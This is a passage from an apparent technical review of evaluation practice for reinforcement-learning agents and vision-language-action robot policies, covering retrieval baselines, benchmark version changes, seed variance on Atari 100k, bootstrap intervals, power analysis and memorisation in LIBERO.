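With the largest number of recordings, REGENT scores higher than R&P in all eight environments of the main table and in all four held-out Procgen games, but lower in both MuJoCo tasks. If the two were equally good, REGENT would win at least 12 of 14 comparisons less than 1% of the time. Counting the two Atari games with missing results as losses would raise that figure to only 4%. This calculation overstates the evidence somewhat, because it treats related tasks, such as locking and unlocking a door, as independent. Still, REGENT's training evidently helps when the body stays the same. In a bin-picking task, increasing the number of recordings from 25 to 100 raised REGENT's score from 0.31 to 0.67, while R&P's stayed at 0.33.

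R&P's strong performance is the more important result, and the large gaps also make it more secure. The best average for any version of JAT was 0.165, about a third of R&P's. The network trained from scratch on the recordings averaged 0.004, though it was a weak baseline because it made only three passes over a small set of recordings. But most of the agents in this comparison did not beat a nearest-neighbour search through the same demonstrations, and researchers should show that a pretrained agent can do so before claiming that pretraining on many environments helps in a new one.

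The scores on familiar environments need more caution. Nine BabyAI tasks have names that form the start of another task's name, as "open" does for "open-door". In the paper's table, each of the nine has exactly the same scores as one of the tasks with the longer name, for both REGENT and JAT. The most likely explanation is that result files were mixed up. No held-out environment has such a name, so the results on unseen tasks are probably unaffected.

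### Procgen scores from another paper

The team trained a separate REGENT on 12 Procgen games and tested it with 2 to 20 demonstrations. They compared it with the multi-trajectory transformer. That model's weights are not public and retraining it would have been expensive, so the team used the best scores that Raparthy and colleagues had published, all with four demonstrations. The table therefore compares the three agents at four demonstrations.

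| Game | Multi-trajectory transformer | R&P | REGENT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jumper | 4.65 ± 0.28 | 4.00 | 5.40 ± 0.57 |
| Ninja | 4.10 ± 0.35 | 5.50 | 7.53 ± 0.34 |
| Climber | 1.85 ± 0.41 | 3.95 | 6.01 ± 0.52 |
| Plunder | 2.50 ± 0.20 | 8.30 | 12.33 ± 0.48 |

The *REGENT* team tested on ten levels per game with five rollouts on each, a tenth as many levels as were used for the transformer's scores. The two teams disagree about the effect of time limits. According to *REGENT*, the transformer probably scored close to random in a couple of games because its makers had to stop rollouts after 200 steps. Raparthy and colleagues write that most episodes in the test games are shorter than that, except in Plunder, and that the limit makes the Plunder comparison meaningless but matters little in the other three games.

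REGENT leads by 3.4 points in Ninja and 4.2 in Climber, too much for the known differences in protocol to explain. But ten levels is a small sample. If the success rate in Ninja varied between levels with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, the choice of levels alone would give REGENT's average a standard error of about one point out of ten. The 0.75-point gap in Jumper is smaller than that, and it would not be statistically significant judged by the three training seeds either.

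R&P, a lookup that tolerates small differences between images, beats the transformer in three of the four games. So although the transformer had outperformed an exact lookup table, its scores are weak evidence that it had learned more than approximate copying.

As the number of recordings grows, R&P narrows the gap with REGENT in some games. The gap falls from 2.0 points with four recordings to 0.5 with twenty in Ninja, and from 2.1 to 0.7 in Climber. This fits the formula, since with more recordings the nearest state is closer and the copied action gets more weight. But individual points on these curves are unreliable. R&P's score in Climber is 3.1 with eight recordings, 5.6 with twelve and 3.8 with sixteen, and there is no obvious reason why four extra recordings should lower it by almost two points.

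R&P's scores also can't all come from the stated 50 rollouts. A Jumper episode scores either 10 points or 0, so an average over 50 rollouts must be a multiple of 0.2. REGENT's scores fit this pattern after accounting for the three seeds, but R&P's include 3.75, 4.25 and 5.25. Forty rollouts would fit all six of R&P's Jumper scores. The difference is small, but it shows that even the two agents the team tested itself were not tested in exactly the same way.

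The paper contradicts itself on two other details. It says five Procgen games were held out but lists results for four. Four must be right, because the other twelve games were in the training set. It also gives Atari's sticky-action probability as 0.05 in the method description, figure captions and tables, but as 0.2 in one sentence of the results, which probably repeats the Procgen value by mistake. The lower value is a milder test, since a replay with twenty button changes would run undisturbed 36% of the time at 0.05 but only 1% of the time at 0.2. In a game as long as Pong, with perhaps hundreds of changes, exact replay would fail at either value.

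### Two versions of Meta-World

Copied scores caused more problems in Meta-World, where the benchmark itself changed. Its makers rewrote the rules for rewarding an agent at each step and did not document the change properly. In a pick-and-place task, the old reward rose to about 1,200 per step, while the new one has a maximum of 10. *Context Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Neuromodulation* (2021) explained in an appendix that its baseline scores differed from the original ones for this reason, but other researchers continued to compare results across the two versions.

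McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-World+*, reran several methods with both the old and new reward functions, using ten training seeds each. On a set of ten tasks, a method called MOORE had a published success rate of 88.7%, against 71.8% for an older method, Soft Modularization. But MOORE's score came from the new rewards, and the older method's score matches what McLean and colleagues got with the old ones. When both were trained on the new rewards, Soft Modularization reached 84.9% and MOORE 83.2%. On the full set of 50 tasks, MOORE's published lead of 12 points became a deficit of half a point.

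Both methods were trained and tested on the same tasks, so this was not a test of generalisation. The mistake would be just as easy to make with held-out tasks, and harder to spot, because there are usually only five of them. More seeds or rollouts would only have measured the wrong difference more precisely. McLean and colleagues recommend that researchers run their own baselines and always state the benchmark version.

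The Meta-World results in *REGENT* avoid this problem because the team retrained JAT and tested all the agents itself. A later paper that copies those results could still run into it. Normalised return gives an expert a score of 1 under either reward function, but it doesn't make intermediate scores comparable. For example, an arm that reaches the object and then drops it may get a large share of the expert's reward under one function and very little under the other.

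### The same idea on physical robots

The REGENT team next worked with a real robot arm. In *RICL*, Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues (2025) took π0-FAST-DROID, an existing vision-language-action model, and trained it further on 400 demonstrations of 20 simple tasks. Each training example contained similar moments from other demonstrations, so that the model would learn to use them. The model blends its output with the nearest recorded action using REGENT's formula, again with λ = 10.

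They then tested it on eight tasks with objects or movements that it had not trained on, such as dragging a squeegee or pushing down a toaster lever. To check that these were unseen, they searched the written descriptions in the original model's robot data and some of the recordings. Two tasks were less novel, using a new version of a familiar kind of object. With 20 demonstrations of each task to retrieve from, the new model succeeded in 31.25% of 80 rollouts, compared with 2.5% for the original model. It reached at least the first intermediate step in up to 83.75%, compared with 21.25% for the original.

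Ten rollouts are too few to tell much about any single task, but a gap of 29 points over eight tasks is unlikely to be chance. The gap reflects the combined effect of the demonstrations and the new training, since the original model received no demonstrations. A better comparison is the original model fine-tuned on the same 20 demonstrations, which succeeded in 19 of 60 rollouts (31.67%). Sridhar and colleagues call this comparable to the new model's 25 successes in 80 rollouts, but the fine-tuned model was tested on only six of the eight tasks, leaving out the two in a kitchen sink. Fine-tuning the new model as well raised its success rate on those six tasks to 61.67%, which is the clearest evidence that the additional training was useful.

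Sridhar and colleagues tried R&P on three of the simpler tasks with the real arm, found low success rates and left it out of the rest. One likely reason is that R&P gets the exact coordinates of the objects in Meta-World but has to search by camera image on the real robot. Two images can look almost the same even when the object has moved a few centimetres, and then the copied movement misses it. R&P's strong results in simulation may therefore be due as much to the simulated tasks as to the method.

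The real-robot experiment varied the number of demonstrations for only one task, moving a plate with an apple on it. With five demonstrations, the model began to behave like the original model, and in one rollout it moved the apple instead of the plate. Sridhar and colleagues conclude that at least ten demonstrations are necessary. This is a rough estimate based on ten rollouts per setting, and other tasks could need more or fewer demonstrations.

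In *When Does Retrieval Help?*, a different team (Liu, Köster and colleagues, 2026) later tested whether it matters which demonstrations the model retrieves. They trained a RICL model for LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, and tested it on 25 tasks with ten starting scenes each. The model succeeded in 40% of rollouts when it retrieved recorded moments by image similarity, as in the original design. It still succeeded in 26% when it retrieved them at random from the recordings of all tasks, although only about 4% of those moments came from the right task.

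Liu and colleagues mention that random retrieval might work this well because demonstrations of other tasks are useful, or because the model largely ignores them. If their version kept the blending formula, the second explanation is more likely, since a randomly chosen moment is usually far from the current one and its action would get almost no weight. A test with no demonstrations would help to separate the two explanations, but the main comparison does not include one.

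When Liu and colleagues searched with states from expert recordings, 87% of the retrieved moments came from the right task, but this fell to 52% when they searched with states the robot actually reached. A robot that has made a mistake is in a situation the expert never recorded, which is when a relevant example would help most.

Retrieval by image similarity beat random choice by 14 points. A scene-by-scene comparison of the two methods gives a p-value of 0.0004, so image similarity is almost certainly better on these 25 tasks. When Liu and colleagues instead treat the tasks as a sample from a larger set, the 95% interval for the gap runs from −0.4 to 28.8 points. That interval includes zero, so 25 tasks were not quite enough to establish that retrieving similar images would help on new ones.

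## Atari 100k: what changes when each method is trained a hundred times

Most comparisons in the last two sections use three or fewer training seeds per method. Training the same methods many more times shows how much such results can vary. Agarwal and colleagues did this on Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 Atari games.

Atari 100k tests each agent on the same game it was trained on, so the scores are not evidence of generalisation. They do show how much luck in training can change a result. Tests on unseen games have this problem too, as well as problems of their own.

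### 18,200 training runs

Atari 100k limits an agent to 100,000 steps in each game, which is two to three hours of play. Published results came mostly from three or five runs per game and rarely from ten or twenty.

Agarwal and colleagues chose five methods that build on an earlier Atari agent called Rainbow: DER, OTR, DrQ, CURL and SPR. They trained each method 100 times on every game and scored each trained agent over 100 test episodes. They did the same for DrQ(ε), a version of DrQ with standard settings, and trained DER another 100 times per game. The 18,200 runs took roughly 2,400 to 3,600 days of GPU time.

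With so many runs, the team could simulate what a laboratory with a smaller budget would have reported. They drew a few runs per game at random, calculated the score, and repeated this 100,000 times. To score a method on this benchmark, researchers usually average its runs within each game and take the median of the 26 averages, so that a very high score in one game can't dominate the result.

The median score varied a lot. With five runs per method, the 95% interval for DrQ(ε)'s lead over DER is 0.01 to 0.21 in normalised score. The interval for SPR's lead over DrQ is −0.09 to 0.18, so five runs are too few to show which of those two is better. OTR is ahead of DER in the published scores, but the larger experiment suggests that DER may be better. SPR's lead over DER was not statistically significant with 5 to 15 runs but became significant with more, so a non-significant result from a few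 runs does not show that two methods are equal.

The team also compared SPR with a copy whose scores they had artificially raised. Reliably detecting a 25% improvement in the median took about 25 runs, and detecting a 10% improvement took 100 runs. When they left the scores unchanged, two sets of 100 runs could still differ by 20%.

Small samples also bias the median. Noise in the averages changes which games fall in the middle, and the errors need not cancel. For SPR, the expected median differs by 0.03 between 5 and 100 runs, over a third of its average lead of 0.08 over DrQ(ε). The size and direction of the bias depend on the method, so it can favour one method over another.

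Fixing the seeds doesn't solve the problem. When the team trained DER twice with the same 100 seeds, the two sets of scores were only weakly correlated, because GPU calculations are not exactly repeatable. Even if they were, fixing the seeds would only reproduce the same scores, without showing how the method does with other seeds.

### Reporting the best score during training

Some published gaps came from unequal protocols. An agent's score rises and falls during training, and each test of it is noisy, so scoring it at the end of training is safer than reporting its highest score along the way. CURL's published score was the highest of ten tests during training. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way, it came out far above CURL's published score. With equal protocols, their data strongly support DER as the better method, although the published scores had suggested the opposite.

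Suppose ten checkpoints are equally good and each test has a standard error of 5 points. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest of the ten scores will on average be 1.54 standard errors, or almost 8 points, above the agent's true score.

The paper on another method, SUNRISE, tried eight settings for each game, with three runs each, and reported the results of the best setting. Agarwal and colleagues imitated this procedure using DER and a dummy setting that had no effect on the agent. Selecting the best result in this way could explain much of SUNRISE's published lead over DER.

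Training ten agents and keeping the best is a different method from training one, and it takes ten times as much training. One set of ten agents is therefore a single run of that method, and a fair test needs several such sets. This holds even if a user would also train several agents and keep the best, which is one defence of such protocols.

Choosing a checkpoint afterwards can also distort tests of robot policies. *VLA-Retain* (2026) tracks robot policies' success across checkpoints during fine-tuning for new camera views. Success with the new views does not consistently track success under other conditions, so the checkpoint that scores best on one may score poorly on the other.

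A claim about unseen environments requires choosing the checkpoint without using the held-out set. Reveron-Fonseca used 32 maps to choose each checkpoint and another 64, which no run had seen, for the final test. He fixed the analysis before opening the final set, which he did only once.

### Four tools on a small table

Agarwal and colleagues recommend several tools for experiments with a few runs. This table contains invented normalised scores for two methods, X and Y, in four games with three runs each.

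| | Method X | Method Y |
|---|---|---|
| Game A | 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 |
| Game B | 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 | 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 |
| Game C | 0.1, 0.1, 0.7 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 |
| Game D | 2.0, 2.4, 3.4 | 1.0, 1.2, 1.4 |
| Mean | 0.95 | 0.63 |
| Median of the game averages | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Interquartile mean | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| 95% interval for the interquartile mean | 0.40 to 0.65 | 0.48 to 0.62 |

X has a much higher mean because of game D, while Y has a higher median. The interquartile mean is a compromise between the mean and the median that drops the lowest three and highest three of a method's twelve scores and averages the other six. For X, those six are 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.7, which gives 0.53.

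The interquartile mean uses the middle half of all scores, so it is less sensitive to chance than the median. In the Atari data, SPR's expected median differs by 0.05 between 3 and 100 runs, but its interquartile mean differs by only 0.006. But the interquartile mean doesn't measure how good the best quarter of runs are or how badly the worst quarter fail, and in the example it leaves out game D completely.

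The interval comes from a stratified bootstrap, which imitates repeating the experiment. A computer draws three scores at random from the three available in each game, with repeats allowed. The bootstrap is "stratified" because every draw contains three scores from each game. For X, one draw might be 0.2, 0.2, 0.4 in game A, 0.5, 0.7, 0.7 in game B, 0.1, 0.7, 0.7 in game C and 2.0, 2.4, 2.4 in game D, which has an interquartile mean of 0.62. The computer repeats this thousands of times, and the interval spans the middle 95% of the resulting means.

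X has the wider interval because of its one lucky run in game C, which some draws leave out and others include two or three times. The two intervals overlap, so they do not show which method is better. The difference could still be significant, so Agarwal and colleagues calculate an interval for the difference itself.

A performance profile gives more detail than a single average by plotting the share of runs that scored above each possible score. In the example, 75% of X's runs and 83% of Y's score above 0.25, but 25% of X's and none of Y's score above 1.5. The curves cross because Y has fewer very low scores and X has more very high ones, so neither method is better at every level.

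The probability of improvement is the chance that a random run of X beats a random run of Y in a randomly chosen game. Each game has nine possible pairs of runs, and a tie counts as half a win. X wins 2 of 9 in each of games A and B, 4 of 9 in game C and all 9 in game D. The average is 17/36, or 47%, even though X's mean is 50% higher than Y's. This measure doesn't reflect the size of a win, so it should be reported with one of the averages.

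Agarwal and colleagues applied the same analysis to Procgen, with ten runs per game for each method. UCB-DrAC had only a 40–50% chance of beating an earlier method, PLR, although its published scores had suggested an improvement. Several other methods published as improvements had only a 50–70% chance of beating the methods they were compared with. On six tasks with simulated bodies from the DeepMind Control Suite, most methods did not consistently rank above those they had reportedly surpassed.

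### How often the intervals contain the true value

A 95% interval should contain the true value in 95% of repeated experiments. Agarwal and colleagues checked this with their 200 runs of DER, treating the result from all 200 as the true value. They drew 10,000 smaller sets from these runs, computed an interval from each, and counted how many intervals contained that value. With ten runs per game, the intervals for the median and the interquartile mean were reliable. With three, they were too narrow, so the team suggests aiming for a level above 95%.

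For an ordinary mean, we can calculate how much too narrow the intervals are. Redrawing from N runs gives, on average, only (N − 1)/N of the true variance, which is two thirds for three runs and nine tenths for ten. If scores are normally distributed and have the same variance in all 26 games, a nominal 95% interval contains the true mean about 88% of the time with three runs and 94% with ten. With only four games, the number in Raparthy and colleagues' Procgen test set, an interval from three runs contains it about 85% of the time.

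The method is unreliable for a single game with only three runs. The chance of drawing the lowest of the three scores three times is 1/27, or 3.7%, which is more than the 2.5% that the interval leaves out at each end, so the interval always runs from the lowest score to the highest. If scores are symmetrically distributed, all three runs fall on the same side of the true mean a quarter of the time, so a "95%" interval contains the mean only 75% of the time. In the DER data, intervals for single games needed at least 20 to 30 runs, and for many games 30 were not enough.

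The stratified bootstrap also keeps the list of games fixed. Its interval reflects only the variation expected from new training runs on the same 26 games, and leaves out the environment term of the earlier formula. A claim about other games requires resampling the games as well. When Agarwal and colleagues did this resampling for 55 games of the full Atari benchmark, the intervals became much wider. A paper that reports the usual stratified interval for a claim about unseen games may therefore make its results look far more precise than they are.

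### How many runs a difference needs

Power analysis is a way to choose the number of runs before an experiment. Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size when it exists, and researchers often aim for 80%. If both methods have the same standard deviation σ between runs, and the true difference is Δ, each method needs about

runs = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ/Δ)² ≈ 16 × (σ/Δ)²

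The 1.96 is the threshold for significance at the 5% level. The 0.84 is a safety margin, without which half of all experiments would miss the threshold by chance. Under this formula, each method needs 16 runs to detect a difference of one standard deviation. With a t-test, which allows for σ being only an estimate, each needs 17.

Colas and colleagues explain the calculation for Welch's t-test, which does not assume that both methods' results vary equally. In one of their examples, 17 runs are enough to detect a slightly smaller difference, 0.9 standard deviations, because the test is one-sided. A one-sided test is appropriate only if the researchers decided before the experiment which method they expected to be better.

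With a two-sided test and 80% power, the smallest detectable difference is about 3 standard deviations for three runs per method, 2 for five, 1.3 for ten and 0.4 for a hundred. The figure for three runs is higher than the 2.3 standard deviations in the earlier rule of thumb because that rule applies to the observed difference between two methods, not the true one. If the true difference were 2.3 standard deviations, about half of all experiments would produce a smaller difference, which would not be significant.

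Three runs are enough to show some differences between methods. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained Rainbow and an older agent, DQN, 100 times each on five Atari games. With each game's scores scaled from 0% (minimum) to 100% (maximum), Rainbow's 5th-percentile run score averaged 49% across the games and DQN's 95th-percentile run score averaged 28%, so almost any choice of runs would rank Rainbow first.

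The formula needs a value for σ, which usually comes from a small pilot experiment. Colas and colleagues warn that five pilot runs can easily make σ look 40% too small. In their example, the researcher would then plan 7 runs instead of 17, and would have a less than even chance of detecting the difference. They recommend at least 20 runs for the pilot and more runs in the main experiment than the formula requires. (For many laboratories, 20 runs would be the whole budget.)

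The number of runs needed also depends on what the researcher measures. In Reveron-Fonseca's ball-fetching task, detecting a gap between two networks' final success rates takes 3 seeds if the gap is 20 percentage points, 11 if it is 10 and 43 if it is 5. Some papers report the share of training runs that "acquired" the task, meaning that they passed a fixed threshold. Detecting a 10-point gap in that share takes 93 seeds. Reducing a score to a yes or no discards much of the information, and retesting the same weights changed whether they passed for 8 of 30 runs.

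*What Broke & Why* (2026) applies the formula to language models trained by reinforcement learning, where σ was about 5 percentage points. Detecting a 5-point gain takes 16 seeds per method, a 3-point gain 44, and a 2-point gain 99. Many published gains are about 2 points, but almost nobody runs a hundred seeds.

### Ten runs or a hundred

Jordan, White and colleagues (2024) go further in *Position*, arguing that bootstrap intervals are unreliable below about 100 seeds per algorithm-environment pair. They ran eight standard algorithms in 14 small classic environments, about 334,000 times per pair, and treated the results as the truth. They then drew 1,000 smaller datasets of each size, from 10 to 1,000 seeds, and checked the resulting intervals against the full results.

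The number of seeds required depended on how the environments were weighted. One caption gives 10, 50 or 100, while the main text gives more than 100 for equal weights. The weighting that was reliable from 10 seeds had intervals too wide to separate the algorithms.

This need not contradict the finding that ten runs are enough on Atari 100k, because the two teams tested different things. Agarwal and colleagues checked one interval for one method. Jordan and colleagues required the intervals for all eight algorithms to be right at the same time in 95% of experiments, so they divided the permitted 5% error rate by the number of algorithm–environment pairs (8 × 14 = 112), which leaves 0.045% for each interval. Only about two of their 10,000 bootstrap draws then lie beyond each end of an interval, and ten runs contain almost no information about such rare outcomes.

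The scores differ too. Atari scores are scaled using fixed human and random scores, while Jordan and colleagues scaled each algorithm's score by the performance of the other algorithms, which is uncertain. They also used the mean rather than the interquartile mean, because they wanted the worst runs to count. Using the mean can't be the whole explanation, since on Atari 100k the intervals for the mean were also reliable with five to ten runs. But it matters if an algorithm occasionally fails completely. If 5% of runs fail, ten runs will contain no failures 60% of the time, and then the bootstrap can't include any in its estimate.

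When Tanaka and Mahmood trained PPO, a common algorithm, 100 times to swing up a pendulum, about 30% of the runs failed completely. The interquartile mean would drop most of these runs. The power calculation assumes that scores are normally distributed, but across 59 tasks, only about a third of the score distributions for PPO and a second algorithm were compatible with a normal distribution. They also point out that an interval for the interquartile mean shrinks as runs are added and doesn't describe how much individual runs differ. Someone who will train a robot policy only once needs to know how large those differences are.

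A reliable interval may still be too wide to be useful. With 100 seeds and equal weights, Jordan and colleagues' intervals averaged 0.15 wide on a scale that mostly runs from 0 to 1. Finding the best of several similar algorithms could take hundreds or thousands of seeds. Ten runs and a stratified interval are a reasonable minimum for a paper that compares two methods on a fixed list of games, but a paper that ranks eight methods needs many more runs.

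Training each method a hundred times may take too much compute. According to Agarwal and colleagues, five runs on each of more than 50 Atari games take over 1,000 GPU days under the standard protocol. At that rate, a hundred runs per game would take over 20,000 GPU days, or about 55 years on one GPU. They designed their tools for three to ten runs because more are rarely feasible, and they doubt that faster computers will help, since researchers move on to harder benchmarks. Tanaka and Mahmood also say that their percentile-based measure is less suitable when a single run needs a great deal of compute, as with large language models.

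Jordan and colleagues agree that training a method a hundred times takes a lot of compute, which is the main reason for their position. They do not expect everyone to do it. They want researchers to make weaker claims about rankings and to run more experiments on why a method works, some of which need only a single training run. Of 144 empirical papers on reinforcement learning at NeurIPS 2022, 91% compared performance and only 35% included an experiment on why a method works. One such experiment is the test of REGENT without its copied action, which shows more about what the agent had learned than a slightly higher average would.

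### Seeds in large robot policies

Researchers who train small agents now usually report more than three seeds. *Reinforcement learning for control of partial differential equations* (2026) calls 5 to 20 runs standard practice. *CIG* (2026) uses five seeds with the interquartile mean and the stratified bootstrap, and calls this the accepted way to report results. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) measured how their intervals narrowed as they added seeds. Most of the narrowing happened by the fifth seed, and they chose to use ten.

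Papers on large robot policies often report only one training run. *RoboSeed* (2026) audited several such policies and found that none had a complete evaluation of at least three independent training seeds, one of its five criteria. *NoTVLA* (2025) states that its success rates come from single checkpoints and leave out the variation between training runs. *PhAIL* (2026) surveyed 13 papers that tested vision-language-action models on real robots and found no confidence intervals in any of them, even for variation between rollouts.

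The few teams that retrained large policies mostly found small differences between training runs. *HIVE-Bench* (2026) trained policies for twelve simulated kitchen tasks with four different image encoders and three seeds each. The standard deviation across seeds was 0.2 to 1.7 percentage points, and the encoders ranked in the same order every time. The best encoder's scores ranged from 28.2% to 32.3%, so a single run could be off by a couple of points. For another robot policy, *When to Switch* (2026) reports an average success rate of 33.3 ± 0.5% over three training runs. On a real robot arm, *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) found no detectable difference between copies of the pretrained policy π0.5 trained with different seeds.

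If the standard deviation is 1 to 2 points, three seeds per method are enough to detect a gap of about 3 to 6 points. That is much better than in small reinforcement learning experiments, probably in part because many large policies start from the same pretrained weights, so the seed has less influence. But pretrained policies can still vary a lot, as the four copies of SmolVLA described earlier did.

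Sharing seeds between methods can further reduce the number of runs needed. *What Makes an Efficient VLA?* (2026) trained two designs with the same five seeds and tested them on LIBERO-Plus, an extension of the LIBERO robot tasks. The designs succeeded in 79.0 ± 1.2% and 77.9 ± 1.5% of rollouts. With an unpaired test, this difference would not be significant, and detecting a true gap of 1.1 points would take about 25 seeds per design. But the two designs' scores rise and fall together from seed to seed. The first design scored higher with all five seeds, by 0.5 to 1.7 points, and a paired t-test gives p < 0.01.

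Sharing seeds between Reveron-Fonseca's two networks brought almost no benefit, so the benefit depends on how similar the methods are. Measuring it requires training both methods with several shared seeds. The other comparisons in *What Makes an Efficient VLA?* use one seed per design.

Scores on a single task can vary much more between training runs than average scores do. A run that happens to be good at one task and bad at another may have an ordinary average, so averaging over twelve tasks removes most of the variation. *When to Switch* therefore warns against reading much into small differences on individual parts of its benchmark.

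*RE-0* (2026) gives a clear example with an agent that controls a robot by writing code. Before additional training, the agent succeeded in 34 of 50 rollouts of a task called "spill". After training, it succeeded in all 50 with the first seed, an apparent gain of 32 percentage points, but in only 33 with each of two other seeds. On a second task, "restack", it succeeded in 4 rollouts before training and in 31, 44 and 36 after training with the three seeds, a clear improvement with every seed.

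A held-out set of two or three tasks is closer to this situation than to a twelve-task average. Even if the average over the training tasks is stable between seeds, the score on unseen tasks may not be, so a developer has to test each retrained copy on the held-out set too.

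## LIBERO: a robot benchmark whose test scenes resemble its training scenes

LIBERO is a set of simulated robot-arm tasks on which most developers of vision-language-action models report a score. Its test scenes are almost the same as its training scenes, so the score can't show that a policy generalises, even if developers train the policy many times. In this section, an environment is a simulated scene, including its objects, lighting and camera position.

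### Forty familiar tasks

LIBERO appeared in 2023 as a benchmark for lifelong learning, in which a robot learns one task after another and should carry over what it knows. Most developers now instead fine-tune a policy on demonstrations of 40 tasks and test it on the same 40. The tasks form four suites of ten. In Spatial, the arm picks up a black bowl from various places, such as the stove or a drawer, and puts it on a plate. In Object, it puts one of ten groceries in a basket. In Goal, the objects stay the same and each task has a different goal, such as opening a drawer or turning on the stove. In Long, each task combines several steps, such as turning on the stove and putting a moka pot on it.

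Each task has 50 demonstrations and 50 fixed starting states for testing. The usual protocol, which *NF-VLA* (2026) follows, runs one rollout from each starting state, or 2,000 in all. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) calls LIBERO the field's "common currency" and lists 21 models with published scores. A simulator costs much less than a real robot, and a program decides whether the arm succeeded. Because everyone uses the same tasks, developers can compare a new model with many earlier ones.

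Scores on LIBERO are now close to the maximum. The policy in *NF-VLA* completed 1,967 of the 2,000 rollouts, and 11 of its 33 failures came from two tasks with drawers. *MachEmbodied-U0* (2026) reports a score of 99.0%. When scores are this high, one or two difficult tasks can determine which model ranks first.

LIBERO tests policies on tasks they were trained on. Zhou and colleagues point out that a test task has the same instruction, objects, scene and goal as the training task. Only the starting positions differ, by amounts that are almost invisible. The test conditions are therefore unseen only in the mildest sense, and a score of 98% means that the policy has learned the 40 tasks it was taught.

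*MINERVA* (2026) shows how little the standard test requires. Its policy has about one million parameters, compared with about three billion for the vision-language-action model π0, and receives a number for each task instead of a written instruction. It still succeeds in about 95% of rollouts on the standard test. When the lighting changes, it succeeds in at most 6.5%, and a version five times as large does no better.

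### Two modified versions

In October 2025, two teams published versions of LIBERO with altered scenes. For LIBERO-PRO, Zhou and colleagues changed one thing at a time and ran 50 rollouts per task. The table shows success rates in percent, averaged over the 40 per-task results because a few of the paper's suite averages don't match those results.

| What changes | OpenVLA | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
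| Nothing | 97 | 92 | 97 |
| Appearance or size of the objects | 96 | 90 | 96 |
| Wording of the instruction | 98 | 92 | 96 |
| Surrounding scene | 68 | 41 | 52 |
| Positions of the objects | 0 | 0.5 | 21 |
| The task itself, such as which object to pick up | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Success rates vary widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. With new object positions in the Goal suite, π0.5 succeeded in 88% to 98% of rollouts on four tasks and in none on the other six. When a model succeeds or fails almost every time on nearly every task, 500 rollouts in a suite provide little more information than one rollout of each of the ten tasks.

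For *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) generated 10,030 variants of the 40 tasks, using seven kinds of change, and ran one rollout on each variant. They tested π0, which had succeeded in 94.2% of rollouts on the original tasks, and OpenVLA-OFT, an improved version of OpenVLA, which had succeeded in 97.6%. They report only 76.5% for the older OpenVLA, so the "OpenVLA" in LIBERO-PRO, at 97%, is probably OpenVLA-OFT. The last column shows OpenVLA-OFT's results after further training on altered scenes.

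| What changes | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT, trained on altered scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | 13.8 | 55.6 | 92.8 |
| Starting pose of the arm | 6.0 | 21.7 | 30.3 |
| Wording of the instruction | 58.8 | 81.0 | 85.8 |
| Lighting | 85.0 | 92.7 | 94.9 |
| Background | 81.4 | 91.0 | 93.9 |
| Image noise | 79.0 | 78.6 | 89.3 |
| Object layout | 68.9 | 68.7 | 77.6 |
| All variants | 53.6 | 67.9 | 79.5 |

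### Controls for memorisation

The high scores with reworded instructions don't show that the policies understand language. When Zhou and colleagues replaced "pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket" with meaningless text such as "xxx", the arm still put the salad dressing in the basket. It also made nearly the same movement when they swapped the dressing for alphabet soup, and when they removed the target object.

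They illustrate these controls with single tasks, but the results in their tables support the same conclusion. In the Long suite, rewording the instructions left π0's success rate unchanged in nine of the ten tasks and changed it by one rollout in 50 in the tenth. If the policy relied on the wording, its success rate would probably have varied more.

Fei and colleagues ran similar controls on whole suites. With a blank instruction, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well in the Object suite as it did with the normal one, and its success rate dropped markedly only in Long. A policy that uses language could still fall back on a habit when it has no instruction, so they also asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup. Success fell almost to zero, and the arm tended to move toward the original object.

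The policies do use their cameras. When Fei and colleagues replaced all images with black frames, success fell to nearly zero. When they blacked out only the third-person camera, three models still succeeded in 43.0%, 43.6% and 67.3% of rollouts using the wrist camera. The first result is weak evidence by itself because black frames are so unlike the training images, but the second is hard to explain if the arm merely replays a recording. The policies also tolerate some changes in object position. When Zhou and colleagues moved objects by increasing distances, OpenVLA and π0 failed completely beyond 0.2 simulator length units, while π0.5 sometimes succeeded up to 0.4. "Memorisation" here therefore means that the policy has learned which movement goes with a familiar view, and can correct small deviations from it.

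### Other explanations for the collapse

A drop to 0% after a change is weaker evidence of memorisation than these controls. If the bowl is in almost the same place in all 50 demonstrations of a task, "go to the bowl" and "go to this spot" produce the same movements, and nothing in the data favours the first rule. A policy that learns the second will fail when the bowl moves, even if it has stored no trajectories. Similarly, if a scene always comes with the same instruction, the image is enough to identify the task. In *APT*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe a related imbalance in robot data, where each recording contains many images and actions but only one sentence.

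How much the failure counts against a policy therefore depends on what the training data contained. Zhou and colleagues built their new tasks only from objects and actions that occur in the training set, so the policies had practised all the parts and failed to recombine them. The camera test in LIBERO-Plus is harsher, with settings that include doubling the camera's distance and moving it around the scene within cones of 15° to 75°, although Fei and colleagues describe the changes that caused some of the largest drops as modest. A policy can learn little about such views from the standard demonstrations, so it could only have learned to handle them in earlier training on other data.

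Later results show that policies can succeed without demonstrations of the altered tasks. The policy in *HABILIS Brain 0* (2026), which had no training on LIBERO-PRO, succeeded in 18% of rollouts with new positions and 21% with new tasks. Xu and colleagues first trained the movement-producing part of their model without language, then added instructions. Their best version averaged 27% over both kinds of change, compared with 11% for π0.5. The models also differ in other ways, so the training order may not explain the gain, but the 0% scores of 2025 were evidently not due to the LIBERO demonstrations alone.

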